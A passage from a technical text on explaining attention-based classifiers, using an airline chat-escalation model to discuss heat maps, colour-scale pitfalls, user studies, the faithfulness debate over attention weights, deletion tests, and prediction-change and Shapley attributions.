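These colours show why a turn stands out, but they don't rank the turns. An agent who assumes that darker means more would mistake dark blue, which marks one flag, for the strongest signal and yellow, which marks two, for the weakest. People with red–green colour blindness would find the colours even harder to read. Beaver and colleagues write that readers would need constant access to a legend, and they recommend the single colour for most applications. That seems right for an agent in a hurry, but a developer looking for faults has more time and more use for knowing why a turn stands out.

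Two colours can also show direction. *ISeeU* (2019), a system that predicts deaths in intensive care, marks measurements in red if they push the prediction towards death and in blue if towards survival. For one 20-year-old patient, the abnormal coma scores were red and the patient's age was blue. This scheme can't be applied directly to attention weights, which are never negative. But changes in attention can be, so an operator could use one colour for turns that gained attention and another for turns that lost it.

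### The whole triangle as a heat map

A heat map shows the whole history by drawing each cell of the table as a coloured square. *DeepSOFA* (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2019) includes such maps for patients in intensive care. Its model estimates the risk of death every hour from 14 measurements, such as blood pressure and urine output. Each time, it spreads its attention over all the hours so far. Darker squares mean higher attention weights.

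One example is a patient who survived after 12 hours in intensive care. Hour 5 had a high weight when it arrived and kept it for the remaining seven hours, which shows up as a dark band. The final weights would show that hour 5 mattered at the end, but not that it had stood out ever since it arrived. The weights apply to whole hours, so they can't show which of the 14 measurements was responsible. Shickel and colleagues looked for the reason in the charts below the map, where creatinine had fallen while urine output and the coma score had risen.

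The picture needs a label showing which way to read it. In the published version of *DeepSOFA*, each column is one moment and the rows are the hours the model could look back on. The text of the preprint (Shickel, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) swaps the rows and columns. A reader who mixes them up would mistake the attention on one hour over time for the attention on all hours at one time.

It is also unclear how much the DeepSOFA history adds to its last step. The formula in the preprint's supplement compares each hour's query with the same hour's key, which would give every hour a fixed score. Because the encoder is causal, the weights at the last step would then determine the whole map. But the text describes comparisons between different hours, so the software probably uses the current hour's query. If so, the earlier steps hold extra information. Either calculation could produce the dark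 band at hour 5.

A heat map of a 12-hour stay has 78 squares, and one of a 112-hour stay has 6,328. For a patient who died after 112 hours, Shickel and colleagues drew only the diagonal, which shows the weight each hour received when it arrived. This gives a single strip that fits under a timeline of the patient's treatment. The strip leaves out every later change in weight, so an hour that became important only later would stay pale.

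The strip also has a built-in downward slope. The first hour always gets a weight of 1.00. If all scores were equal, the second hour would get 0.50, the tenth 0.10 and the last less than 0.01. Shickel and colleagues report several changes in attention at the beginning and end of this stay. Some of the early changes may come from the slope alone, but a dark bar near the end is harder to explain that way.

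Two later clinical papers use attention from a single run of the model rather than a history. *Visual prompt engineering for multimodal and irregularly sampled medical data* turns measurements into chart images and overlays the attention weights on them. *XAI for In-hospital Mortality Prediction via Multimodal ICU Data* (2023) includes the attention map from a Transformer's last block and random importance values among the baselines for its explanations.

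### A line for each input

A line chart shows the size and timing of each change more precisely than shades do, because people can read a height against an axis. Each turn gets a line that starts when the turn arrives. This works well for a three-turn chat, but the longest airline chat would need 43 lines.

Wang, Wang and Ma (2020), in *Interactive Visualization for Explaining Value-level Feature Attribution in Event Prediction with RNNs*, found that sudden jumps were hard to see in an earlier tool because it drew many sequences over each other and the lines crossed. To avoid this, an operator could colour only the few turns whose attention changes most and leave the rest grey.

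Because of dilution, lines of raw weights nearly always slope downwards, which can look to an agent like fading interest in the older messages. Multiplying each weight by the number of turns so far helps, because an equal share then always equals 1. For the chat that begins "Hi. I need help.", this gives:

| Prefix | Attention weights | Multiples of an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
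| Turns 1–2 | 0.80, 0.20 | 1.60, 0.40 |
| Turns 1–3 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.02, 0.99, 0.99 |

The raw weight of turn 1 falls at both steps, but its multiple rises to 1.60 and then drops to 1.02. Turn 1 therefore stood out after the second message and lost its lead after the third. The correction is incomplete because a new turn that takes more than an equal share still lowers the older multiples. If the third turn took half the attention and the older scores stayed the same, the multiple for turn 1 would fall from 1.60 to 1.20. Log-ratios avoid this problem but are harder to explain to an agent.

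### Averages over many sequences

Developers may want to know where attention usually falls. They can average it over many chats, but chats differ in length. If attention peaks one turn before escalation in both a three-turn and a six-turn chat, the peaks are at turns 2 and 5. Counting turns back from the escalation lines them up.

The average should use multiples of an equal share here too. Otherwise, a last turn with a weight of 0.33 in a three-turn chat and one with 0.125 in an eight-turn chat would look different, although both have an equal share. The chart also needs to show the number of chats at each position. At most 5% of the airline chats have more than eight turns, so the average nine turns from the end would come from very few chats. Shickel and colleagues print the number of patients below their charts of average predicted risk, which they align once at admission and once at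 discharge or death.

Alignment is simpler for Katrompas and Metsis, whose sequences have a fixed length. They call each average a temporal attention signature and draw it as a strip of shades or a dotted line over the original signal. Before averaging, they rank the time steps in each sequence by attention and check that the ranks agree across sequences. This check is useful because an average of sequences that disagree may not describe any of them. In 7,044 weather sequences with the same label, each of the five days had its usual rank in 89% to 98% of the sequences.

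However, they also rescale each sequence so that its lowest weight becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Weights of 0.19, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.21 and weights of 0.02, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.38 both become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The signature therefore shows which time steps rank higher but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

An average can also hide two opposite patterns. If half the chats have weights of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 and the other half have 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the average is 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. This suggests that the classifier usually divides its attention evenly between the first and last turns, although it doesn't do so in any of these chats.

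Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, show how much attention averaged over patients can differ from attention for a single patient. Their model predicts daily events such as sepsis and heart attacks over the first 14 days in intensive care. Averaged over all patients, attention is strongest in the early days. The maps for single patients highlight particular treatments around the event, such as nitroglycerin on the day of a heart attack. The average is taken by day since admission, so it mixes patients whose events happen on different days. Short stays may also explain part of the early emphasis, since few patients stay for all 14 days.

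Wang and colleagues warn that adding up the sequences in each class can mislead, especially when one class is much larger. Their system, ViSFA, takes samples of equal size, groups similar sequences and draws bands showing the spread within each group. The bands show measured values, such as the dose of a drug, at the moments with high attention. This keeps more variety than a single average, but the software also removes outliers, and the user can adjust how many. A picture may therefore look smooth partly because outliers were removed. In most of their experiments, the software found only one main group.

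### When the colour scale creates the pattern

The same weights can look flat or strongly uneven depending on how the software turns numbers into colours. Here are four ways to shade the last row of the three-turn chat, where 0 is white and 1 is the darkest blue:

| Colour scale | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from 0 to 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Divided by the highest weight in the row | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
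| Stretched from the lowest to the highest weight in the row | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Stretched from the lowest to the highest weight in the whole table | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Stretching the color scale to fit each row turns a difference of 0.01 into the difference between white and the darkest blue. An agent would think that turn 1 had caused the escalation. Using one scale for the whole table avoids this and makes rows comparable, but the first cell is always 1.00, which leaves the later rows pale. It is better to leave out the first row, which holds no information, or to shade each cell by how many times an equal share of attention it received.

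Cut-offs can also make a small difference visible. Suppose a turn has only one turn after it, and the context flag goes to the turn whose score moved. If its score moves by 0.09, it gets neither the context flag nor the variation flag. If its score moves by 0.13, it gets both, and its shade is two steps darker. When two turns have equal scores, moving one score by that extra 0.04 changes their weights by only 0.01.

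The cut-off for flatness changes what the shading means. A chat with weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 has an $\alpha$ of 0.17 and counts as flat, so the agent sees the flags. With weights of 0.51, 0.245 and 0.245, $\alpha$ is 0.19 and the agent sees the weights. Dark blue means many changes in attention in the first chat and a high final weight in the second. Unless the screen labels the two displays differently, the agent can't tell which one is shown.

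Printed numbers can cause the same confusion. Freeman and colleagues print 0.33 under "HAN Weight" for every turn of both the six-turn reservation chat and a seven-turn chat, and the patent has 0.3 for every turn of a five-turn chat. Equal shares of attention would be smaller in a longer chat, so these figures can't be each turn's share. In the adjacent "Our Weight" column, 0.33 means a turn has one flag out of three. Readers can catch this kind of mistake by adding up the column, since attention weights must sum to 1 and six times 0.33 is almost 2.

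### What users prefer and how well they perform

Reviewers in the 2018 study rated only one display, so the study can't show whether another would have done better. Two studies from 2025 compare several displays, but both use ordinary attention rather than attention histories.

In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to sort 200 research articles each by type of study. For each article, the experts saw a model's suggested label, its probability and the abstract. The abstract was either plain text or marked to show the model's attention to each word in one of three ways: a coloured background, darker and paler words, or a bar under each word. People generally judge lengths more accurately than shades, so the bars should have worked best.

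The experts liked the bars least. For systematic reviews, they rated the helpfulness of highlighting at 2.58 out of 5 with a coloured background and 1.75 with bars. For randomised trials, text in darker and paler shades scored 2.34 and bars 1.62. All four ratings are below the middle of the scale. The experts found the model's probability more helpful than any of the highlighting, rating it above 4 for every type of article.

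They also rated their workload and their own performance from 0 to 100:

| Display | Mental demand | Frustration | Own performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Coloured background | 37.2 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Darker and paler words | 49.1 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

A coloured background seemed to make the task less demanding, but the experts thought they did best with plain text. With five people and standard deviations of about 15 to 30 points, these differences are weak evidence. Carvallo and colleagues don't report how accurately the experts sorted the articles with each display, so the study doesn't show whether the experts did better with the displays they preferred.

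Seo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) measured performance in *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models*. Their tool, SAVIS, draws a dot for each pair of sentences, with a stronger colour for more attention, and shows the sentences when the user points at the dot. For a Wikipedia article, this reduces a map of 2,233 tokens on each side to one of 50 sentences on each side. The colour shows the highest attention between a token in one sentence and a token in the other, over all layers and heads, so a single strong link can give a pair of long sentences a strongly coloured dot.

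Twenty participants looked for errors in a language model's ratings of 100 public comments and 230 product reviews, and rewrote the model's instructions to fix those errors. They had an hour for each set. BertViz and Dodrio are older tools that show attention between tokens.

| Display | Errors found in comments | Errors found in reviews | Final accuracy on comments | Final accuracy on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
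| None | 1.5 | 1.8 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| BertViz | 5.3 | 6.1 | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| Dodrio | 6.9 | 7.4 | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| SAVIS | 7.2 | 7.8 | 88.5% | 85.0% |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 | 9.0 | 91.8% | 87.7% |

The model's accuracy started at 77.5% on the comments and 82.5% on the reviews. Participants did better with any of the displays than without one, and best with an overview by sentence plus details by token. Seo and colleagues report averages without their spread and don't say what order people used the tools in. They also didn't test displays of scrambled attention, so some of the benefit could come from making the text easier to move through.

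The participants' task was close to that of a developer improving a classifier, who can spend an hour exploring, whereas an agent needs to find the right message in seconds. The results from the medical experts favour a coloured background over bars for the agent's task, but nobody has yet tested whether shading by attention history makes agents faster or more accurate.

### What the display should state

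A label beside the chat should state what the shading measures, at which step, and what each shade means. For ordinary attention, it could read, "Attention on each message at the moment of transfer, compared with an equal share. White: none. Medium blue: an equal share. Darkest blue: three times an equal share or more." The scale should stay the same even if the chat is too short for any message to reach three times an equal share, so that a shade means the same thing in every chat.

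The shading from 2018 needs a different label: "How many of the three kinds of attention change each message showed between the start of the chat and the transfer. White: none. Darkest blue: all three." Freeman and colleagues told their reviewers that darker messages had more influence on the escalation, a much stronger claim than a count of changes can support.

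## Whether an attention history explains the decision

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Suppose the airline classifier escalates a chat because of the word "live" in "contact live animal desk", but the screen darkens a message in which the user complains about waiting. The agent would find that explanation convincing, even though it isn't faithful. If the screen darkened "contact live animal desk" instead, the explanation would be faithful, but the agent might take it for a mistake.

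Freeman and colleagues take the changing weights as a sign that each turn's influence varied with the state of the conversation. They don't spell out how this leads to the final decision, but the argument has to run roughly like this:

1. At each step, the attention weight on a turn shows how much the classifier draws on that turn.
2. A change in the weight therefore shows a change in the turn's role.
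3. What happened at earlier steps bears on the final decision.
4. So the turns whose attention moved influenced the decision.

If any of the first three statements is false, the fourth doesn't follow.

### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers argued in 2019 over whether attention weights show which inputs a classifier uses. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on classifiers built like the turn-level stage of the airline network, but with words as inputs. They reasoned that if the weights explain predictions, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

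Jain and Wallace used two other measures of importance. Leave-one-out deletes a word, runs the classifier again and records how much the output changes. The gradient measures how quickly the output changes with the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Where the table gives two numbers, they are the averages for the two classes.

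| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradient, with a simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences, positive or negative | 0.38, 0.40 | 0.33, 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| News articles | 0.35, 0.42 | 0.32, 0.35 | 0.75, 0.77 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38, 0.47 | 0.38, 0.44 | 0.68 |
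| Type of anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on a little under 70% of word pairs, where unrelated rankings would agree on 50%. The agreement is much higher in the last column, which is for an encoder that processes each word on its own. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the low agreement, because each of its hidden states can contain information from every word, while a heat map shows that state's weight beside only one word.

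"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights lead to different predictions by shuffling each text's weights 100 times. It also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, and found them for many texts. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", with practically the same output. In the diabetes task, however, a few words indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

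Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth for importance. They also concede that unimportant words may have lowered the correlations, so attention could still agree well with the other measures on the top few words, which are the ones readers of a heat map look at.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a trained network's attention weights can't vary freely, because part of the network computes them from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, so attention might provide one explanation among several.

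They then set a harder test by training a whole second classifier to copy the first one's outputs while attending as differently as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(a_a \parallel a_b)$$

TVD is the distance between the two classifiers' predictions, KL measures how much their attention weights differ, and λ sets the balance between the two. Such copies exist. On film reviews, one copy's weights differed from the originals by an average of 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69, while its predictions differed by only 0.014. The copies' weights differed a lot from the originals, though they couldn't differ as much as weights chosen separately for each text.

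Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the original weights hold information about the words themselves. They trained a simple classifier that reads each word without its neighbours and imposed attention weights on it. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
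| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copy trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple classifier more than the weights it learned itself, and on three of the four tasks the copies' weights were far worse. So ordinary attention tends to pick out useful words, but this doesn't show that the classifier's output depended on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that their results should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful account of a decision.

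The result may not hold for every task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention in question answering and in judging whether one sentence follows from another. But deciding whether to escalate is a classification task, and copies with different attention do exist for that kind of task.

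### Hidden states that drift away from their words

Tutek and Šnajder traced the problem to training. Training a network only to predict labels does not require it to keep the information about each word in that word's hidden state. Besides the penalty on distance from the word vector, they tried appending the word vector to the hidden state, adding it to the state, and training the network to also predict masked words from their context.

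They then shuffled the attention weights. If shuffling barely lowers the F1 score, it doesn't matter much which words get the weight. The table shows how many F1 points each version lost.

| Task | Ordinary encoder | Word vector appended | Penalty on distance | Guessing hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| News articles | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
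| Film reviews | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Type of anaemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

The penalty and the guessing task made the label depend much more on where the attention went, and lowered F1 before shuffling by at most 2.7 points. Appending the word vector mostly made little difference. The measurements for adding it suggest that a hidden state must exclude other words' information as well as keep its own word's. On news articles, adding the vector raised the estimated information that a hidden state shares with its own word from 1.94 to 5.47, more than the penalty did (4.08). Yet the average word on its own still gave the right label a probability of 0.82, compared with 0.62 under the penalty.

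Stacking more recurrent layers seems to weaken the link between attention and the decision. In preliminary experiments on film reviews, shuffling lowered the ordinary encoder's score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Tutek and Šnajder don't regard their remedies as sufficient, and warn that a single bad explanation could have consequences if people act on it.

These remedies also limit what an attention history can add to its last row. They keep each hidden state closer to its own turn, so later turns can change it less, and with a fixed query only those changes give the history information that its last row lacks. The airline's history therefore adds information only to the extent that hidden states absorb later turns, and the more they absorb, the more the weight on a turn is also a weight on other turns.

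### Deletion tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have tested attention by deleting inputs. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It encodes each sentence separately and compares the sentences with queries computed from the text of each law. It has three attention heads for each law, and the explanation is the top sentence from each head, so at most three sentences. Pawar and colleagues ran the classifier without these sentences and then on these sentences alone.

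| | Indian criminal law | European human rights law |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions tested | 59,087 | 1,657 |
| Average sentences per case | 57 | 72 |
| Predictions lost without the top sentences | 43.0% | 12.2% |
| Predictions kept with only the top sentences | 70.9% | 90.2% |

Losing 43% of predictions after deleting at most three sentences suggests that the sentences chosen by attention mattered. But Pawar and colleagues don't report what happens when they delete three random sentences, so it's hard to say how much of the effect comes from choosing by attention. They think the 12.2% is low because the human rights cases are long and repetitive. The same thing could happen in a chat where the user types "check refund status" three times, since deleting one copy leaves two.

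This classifier encodes each sentence separately, which makes its attention weights easier to trust. But the separate encodings, together with a fixed query for each law, also mean that an attention history would add no information beyond the final weights.

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, included a random baseline. They masked the words each method ranked highest in texts classified by BERT and measured how much the output for the predicted class fell. A larger fall means the method found words that mattered more to the prediction.

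| Method | Single sentences | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same attention, weighted by gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

BERT predicts the label from the final hidden state of the classification token. SHAP estimates each word's contribution by masking many combinations of words. Attention beats chance on all three datasets, but both methods that also use the model's output beat attention.

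An input that a model uses may still not help it. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, added a gate to models that choose evidence for answering a question. The gate multiplies the attention output for each passage by a number between 0.05 and 1. This number averaged 0.89 for passages that support the answer and about 0.5 for distractors, so the models learned to suppress much of the attention output from distractors. Ranking improved only slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914. In the airline classifier, the exact split of the class score shows that a heavily weighted turn can also count against escalation.

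Other researchers test whether highlighting is plausible by comparing it with the words that people mark. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict people's marks from BERT's attention patterns. On a task it hadn't trained on, the network matched the marks with an F1 score between 0.40 and 0.47, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for raw attention. On judgements of grammar, raw attention did worse than random marking.

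Mihaila prefers this measure partly because deletion tests produce unnatural text and the remaining words can make up for the deleted ones. Both objections are fair, but a network trained to agree with people could learn to mark the words people would choose even when the classifier relied on others. The airline reviewers' ratings have the same limitation.

### What a change in weight can mean

Even if the weights perfectly reflected each turn's role at every step, changes in them could mislead. A turn can lose weight through dilution without any change in its role. A weight change caused by re-encoding is more likely to reflect a change of role, but re-encoding also changes the content of the turn's hidden state, so the turn can gain attention because of words the user wrote in a later turn.

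A turn can also gain attention and lose influence at the same time. In this invented example, the middle column shows how strongly the hidden state of turn 1 favours escalation:

| Prefix | Weight of turn 1 | Support for escalation | Contribution to the class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 1–2 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Turns 1–3 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

An input's attention weight can double while its contribution to the decision halves. If all the hidden states are nearly alike (high conicity), attention can also move from one turn to another with almost no effect on the label.

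Some changes in attention may also depend on the random values from which training starts. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight versions of each classifier from different starting values. The versions attended to much the same words in single sentences, but their attention varied widely on discharge summaries for patients without diabetes. If a retrained airline classifier moved its attention between different turns than the original did, the original movement would still describe the original classifier, but it would provide little information about the chat.

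### Earlier runs leave no trace in the last one

Under restart-incremental reading, the attention history plays no part in producing the final label, because the final run starts from the messages alone and uses no attention weights from earlier runs. The label and the final attention weights would be the same if the operator deleted the earlier rows, or first ran the classifier at turn 3, on the whole chat.

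An attention history can still contain evidence about the classifier. Each earlier run is in effect a deletion test with the newest turns removed, so it shows how the network processes the older turns without them. But these runs can't show what would happen if turn 1 were missing and turns 2 and 3 were present.

An operator could also make the decision depend on earlier runs, for example by transferring a chat only after two "escalate" labels in a row. The decision would then use the earlier run's label but not its attention weights.

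### Why this label, and why now

Someone who asks why a chat escalated may want to know why the classifier gave the whole chat this label, or why it did so at this turn and not one turn earlier. Take an invented chat with three turns:

- Turn 1: "My flight is cancelled and I have to be home tonight"
- Turn 2: "rebook flight"
- Turn 3: "that didn't work"

Suppose the classifier gives these labels to different parts of it:

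| Turns in the input | Label |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | carry on |
| 1, 2 and 3 | escalate |
| 2 and 3 | carry on |
| 1 and 3 | escalate |

Without turn 1, the chat would carry on, so the cancelled flight is part of the reason for the label. The agent needs to know this to help.

A developer who thinks that chats escalate too late would want to know why the label changed at this step. Turn 1 was already there one step earlier, when the label was still "carry on". The new element is turn 3, the report that rebooking had failed.

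In a live chat, the newest turn is always part of why the classifier changed its label, because the label was "carry on" before that turn arrived. This is clear without attention weights. The attention history could also show which older turn the newest one made relevant. If the score of turn 1 jumped when "that didn't work" arrived, the classifier may have connected the failed attempt with the urgent request.

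Only the change between the last two rows bears directly on this question, but the flags from 2018 don't distinguish between steps. The attention flag is especially unhelpful here because, in most of the flat escalations, attention didn't change from uneven to flat at the last turn.

### Causal transformers are different

In a causal transformer, the run on the full sequence includes the computations from the earlier, shorter runs, because new tokens don't change the hidden states of old ones. New tokens attend to those states. Suppose token 3 attends mostly to token 1 in the first layer. Information about token 1 then becomes part of token 3's hidden state. When token 7 attends to token 3 in the second layer, it receives some of that information even if it gives token 1 no weight.

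Token 7's attention alone would not show the route from token 1, but the attention history would. The earlier attention helped produce the output here, so the third statement in the argument holds. If a system removes some old tokens from the model's memory, which ones stay available also matters. Attention weights may still not show which tokens the model uses, because these hidden states, too, mix information from many tokens.

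This does not help a probe with a fixed query on top of such a model, because the probe's own weights affect its output but not any later step.

### The best case for attention histories

The strongest practical argument for the airline method is that it needs no extra runs of the classifier. Deleting one turn at a time would need extra runs, though not many for short chats. An eight-turn chat would need seven new runs of seven turns each, because the run without the last turn already exists. Those runs would take 49 steps in each direction, compared with the 36 that the classifier has already taken. The saving matters more for long sequences and large models.

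Attention histories also reflect context. A list of warning words would not distinguish between the two "petsafe" messages in the pet chat. The shading does, although part of the difference may come from their positions.

For debugging, an attention history only has to suggest where to look, as it did with the word "live". The method may save a developer time even if half of these hints are no help, but an agent has no chance to check them.

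### Tests that could decide the matter

An operator could test whether the shading is faithful by deleting turns from escalated chats and recording how far the probability of escalation falls. Deleting a whole message distorts the input less than deleting a word from a sentence, because the result still looks like a chat. If a user has sent the same message several times, the test should also delete all the copies together.

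The natural baselines are random highlighting and highlighting the latest turn. But the latest turn has an unfair advantage in a live chat, because deleting it restores the previous prefix, which the classifier labelled "carry on", and so always reverses the decision. A fair test would keep the latest turn and compare only the older ones. The operator could delete each older turn separately and check whether deleting the darkest one lowers the probability more than deleting the average older turn, and more than deleting the most recent older turn. If deleting the darkest turn has no more effect than the average, the shading isn't faithful, even if reviewers like it.

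This test would need chats with at least three turns, and preferably more than the 85 such chats in the 2018 ratings. If deleting the darkest older turn reversed 40% of 85 decisions, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so the test could detect a large advantage over chance but not a small one.

Synthetic chats would allow a stricter test, because the researcher decides what causes the escalation. The test would work better if the cause had two parts in separate turns. For example, a chat could count as an escalation only if the user mentions a medical appointment and, at least two turns later, writes "still waiting". With a single planted phrase, the classifier would escalate as soon as the phrase appeared, so the cause would always be the latest turn. The researcher would train the classifier on the two-part chats, then delete each part to confirm that the classifier had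 learned the rule.

The shading should then mark the appointment as well as the final message. In a five-turn chat, picking one of the four older turns at random would find the appointment 25% of the time, and highlighting the latest turn would never find it. The classifier might learn the rule so well that its attention is rarely flat, and then the 2018 method wouldn't apply. Penalizing uneven weights during training would produce more flat cases.

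A researcher could also adapt Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with imposed weights by turning each chat's shades into weights that sum to 1 and imposing them on a simple classifier that reads each turn on its own. Equal weights are the right baseline because ordinary attention is roughly equal across turns in these chats. If the shades helped no more than equal or shuffled weights, they would hold little information about which turns matter. If they did help more, the researcher would still need the deletion test to show that the original classifier had used those turns.

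## Tracking the change in the prediction instead

The airline classifier outputs a probability of escalation after every turn, and the operator can save these probabilities as easily as the attention weights. If the probability jumps when a message arrives, that message changed the output at that point. An explanation based on these jumps doesn't rely on attention weights being faithful.

Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, used this idea to explain text classifiers built on decoder-only Transformers, the causal models behind systems like GPT. Such a classifier normally computes its label at the last token. Kariyappa and colleagues apply the same output layer at every earlier token as well. Because the model is causal, a single run gives a prediction for every prefix. If $p_i$ is the score of the class being explained after $i$ inputs, then the credit for input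 $i$ is

$$\phi_i = p_i - p_{i-1}$$

An input can be a token, a word or a whole sentence. A positive credit means that the input raised the score, and a negative credit means that it lowered it. The credits add up to the total change, because every score except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = (p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_n - p_{n-1}) = p_n - p_0$$

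Here $p_0$ is the score before any input. It affects only the credit of the first input.

Kariyappa and colleagues use the class scores from before the softmax. Like raw attention scores, these can all rise by the same amount without changing the probabilities. With two labels, the operator can avoid this problem by using the difference between the two scores, which equals the log-odds $\ln(p/(1-p))$ of the saved probability $p$.

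The airline classifier runs again on each prefix, so its saved outputs are its real predictions for the shorter chats. A decoder trained to label only complete texts may predict poorly partway through. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (2025) describes decoders trained on every prefix, with the loss averaged over each text's prefixes so that long texts don't count for more.

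### One order out of many

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a total among players who produced it together. To calculate them for a chat, imagine adding the turns to an empty chat one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of turn $i$ is the average change in the score when that turn is added:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shapley}} = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ f(\text{turns before } i, \text{ and } i) - f(\text{turns before } i) \right]$$

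Three turns can be ordered in 6 ways and eight turns in 40,320. A single run of Progressive Inference uses only the order in which the turns arrived. The changes in the prediction add up to the same total in every order, so the Shapley values also add up to that total.

The two methods can disagree when a late message changes the meaning of an earlier one. Take an invented chat:

- Turn 1: "Great service as always"
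- Turn 2: "flight status"
- Turn 3: "you've cancelled my flight twice"

Turn 1 looks like praise until turn 3 shows that it was sarcastic. Suppose the classifier gives these log-odds of escalation, where a positive number means "escalate":

| Turns in the input | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| None | −2 |
| 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 |
| 1 and 2 | −3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |

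As the messages arrive, the log-odds go from −2 to −3, stay there, and then jump to 1. The next table compares the resulting credits with the Shapley values and with the drop in the final log-odds when the operator leaves out one turn.

| Turn | Change in prediction | Shapley value | Drop when left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 6 |

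The prediction moved towards escalation only at turn 3, and moved away from it at turn 1. But without turn 1, the log-odds would be −1 and the chat would carry on. Turn 1 has a positive Shapley value because it lowers the log-odds by 1 in the three orders where it comes before turn 3 and raises them by 2 in the other three. The leave-one-out drops add up to more than the total change because the drops for turns 1 and 3 both include the effect of combining those turns.

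An attention history could point back to turn 1. Suppose turn 1's attention score rises from −1.3 to 0 when turn 3 arrives, while the scores of turns 2 and 3 are 0. The final weights are all 0.33, so ordinary shading doesn't distinguish the turns. Before turn 3 arrived, turn 1 had 0.21 of the weight and turn 2 had 0.79, so turn 1 has gained a lot of attention relative to turn 2. This is only a hint, but the operator can check it by running the classifier once without turn 1.

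Shapley values can also be tracked as the sequence grows. After turn 2, they are −1 for turn 1 and 0 for turn 2. After turn 3, they are 0.5, 0 and 2.5 for turns 1, 2 and 3. The value of turn 1 has risen by 1.5 and turn 3 has added 2.5, for a total jump of 4 in the output. These changes measure how much of the jump each turn accounts for, which changes in attention do not.

### Several runs with gaps

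A single run can show the effect of turn 3 after turns 1 and 2, but not its effect after turn 1 alone. Kariyappa and colleagues' multi-pass version covers such cases by masking some inputs and running the model again. Each masked run also gives a prediction at every position. With six inputs, for example, a single run that masks only input 2 gives predictions for five different subsets: input 1; inputs 1 and 3; inputs 1, 3 and 4; inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5; and inputs 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

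The method then looks for credits that, when added up, come as close as possible to the prediction for each subset $S$:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{S} w(S) \left( p_S - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \right)^2$$

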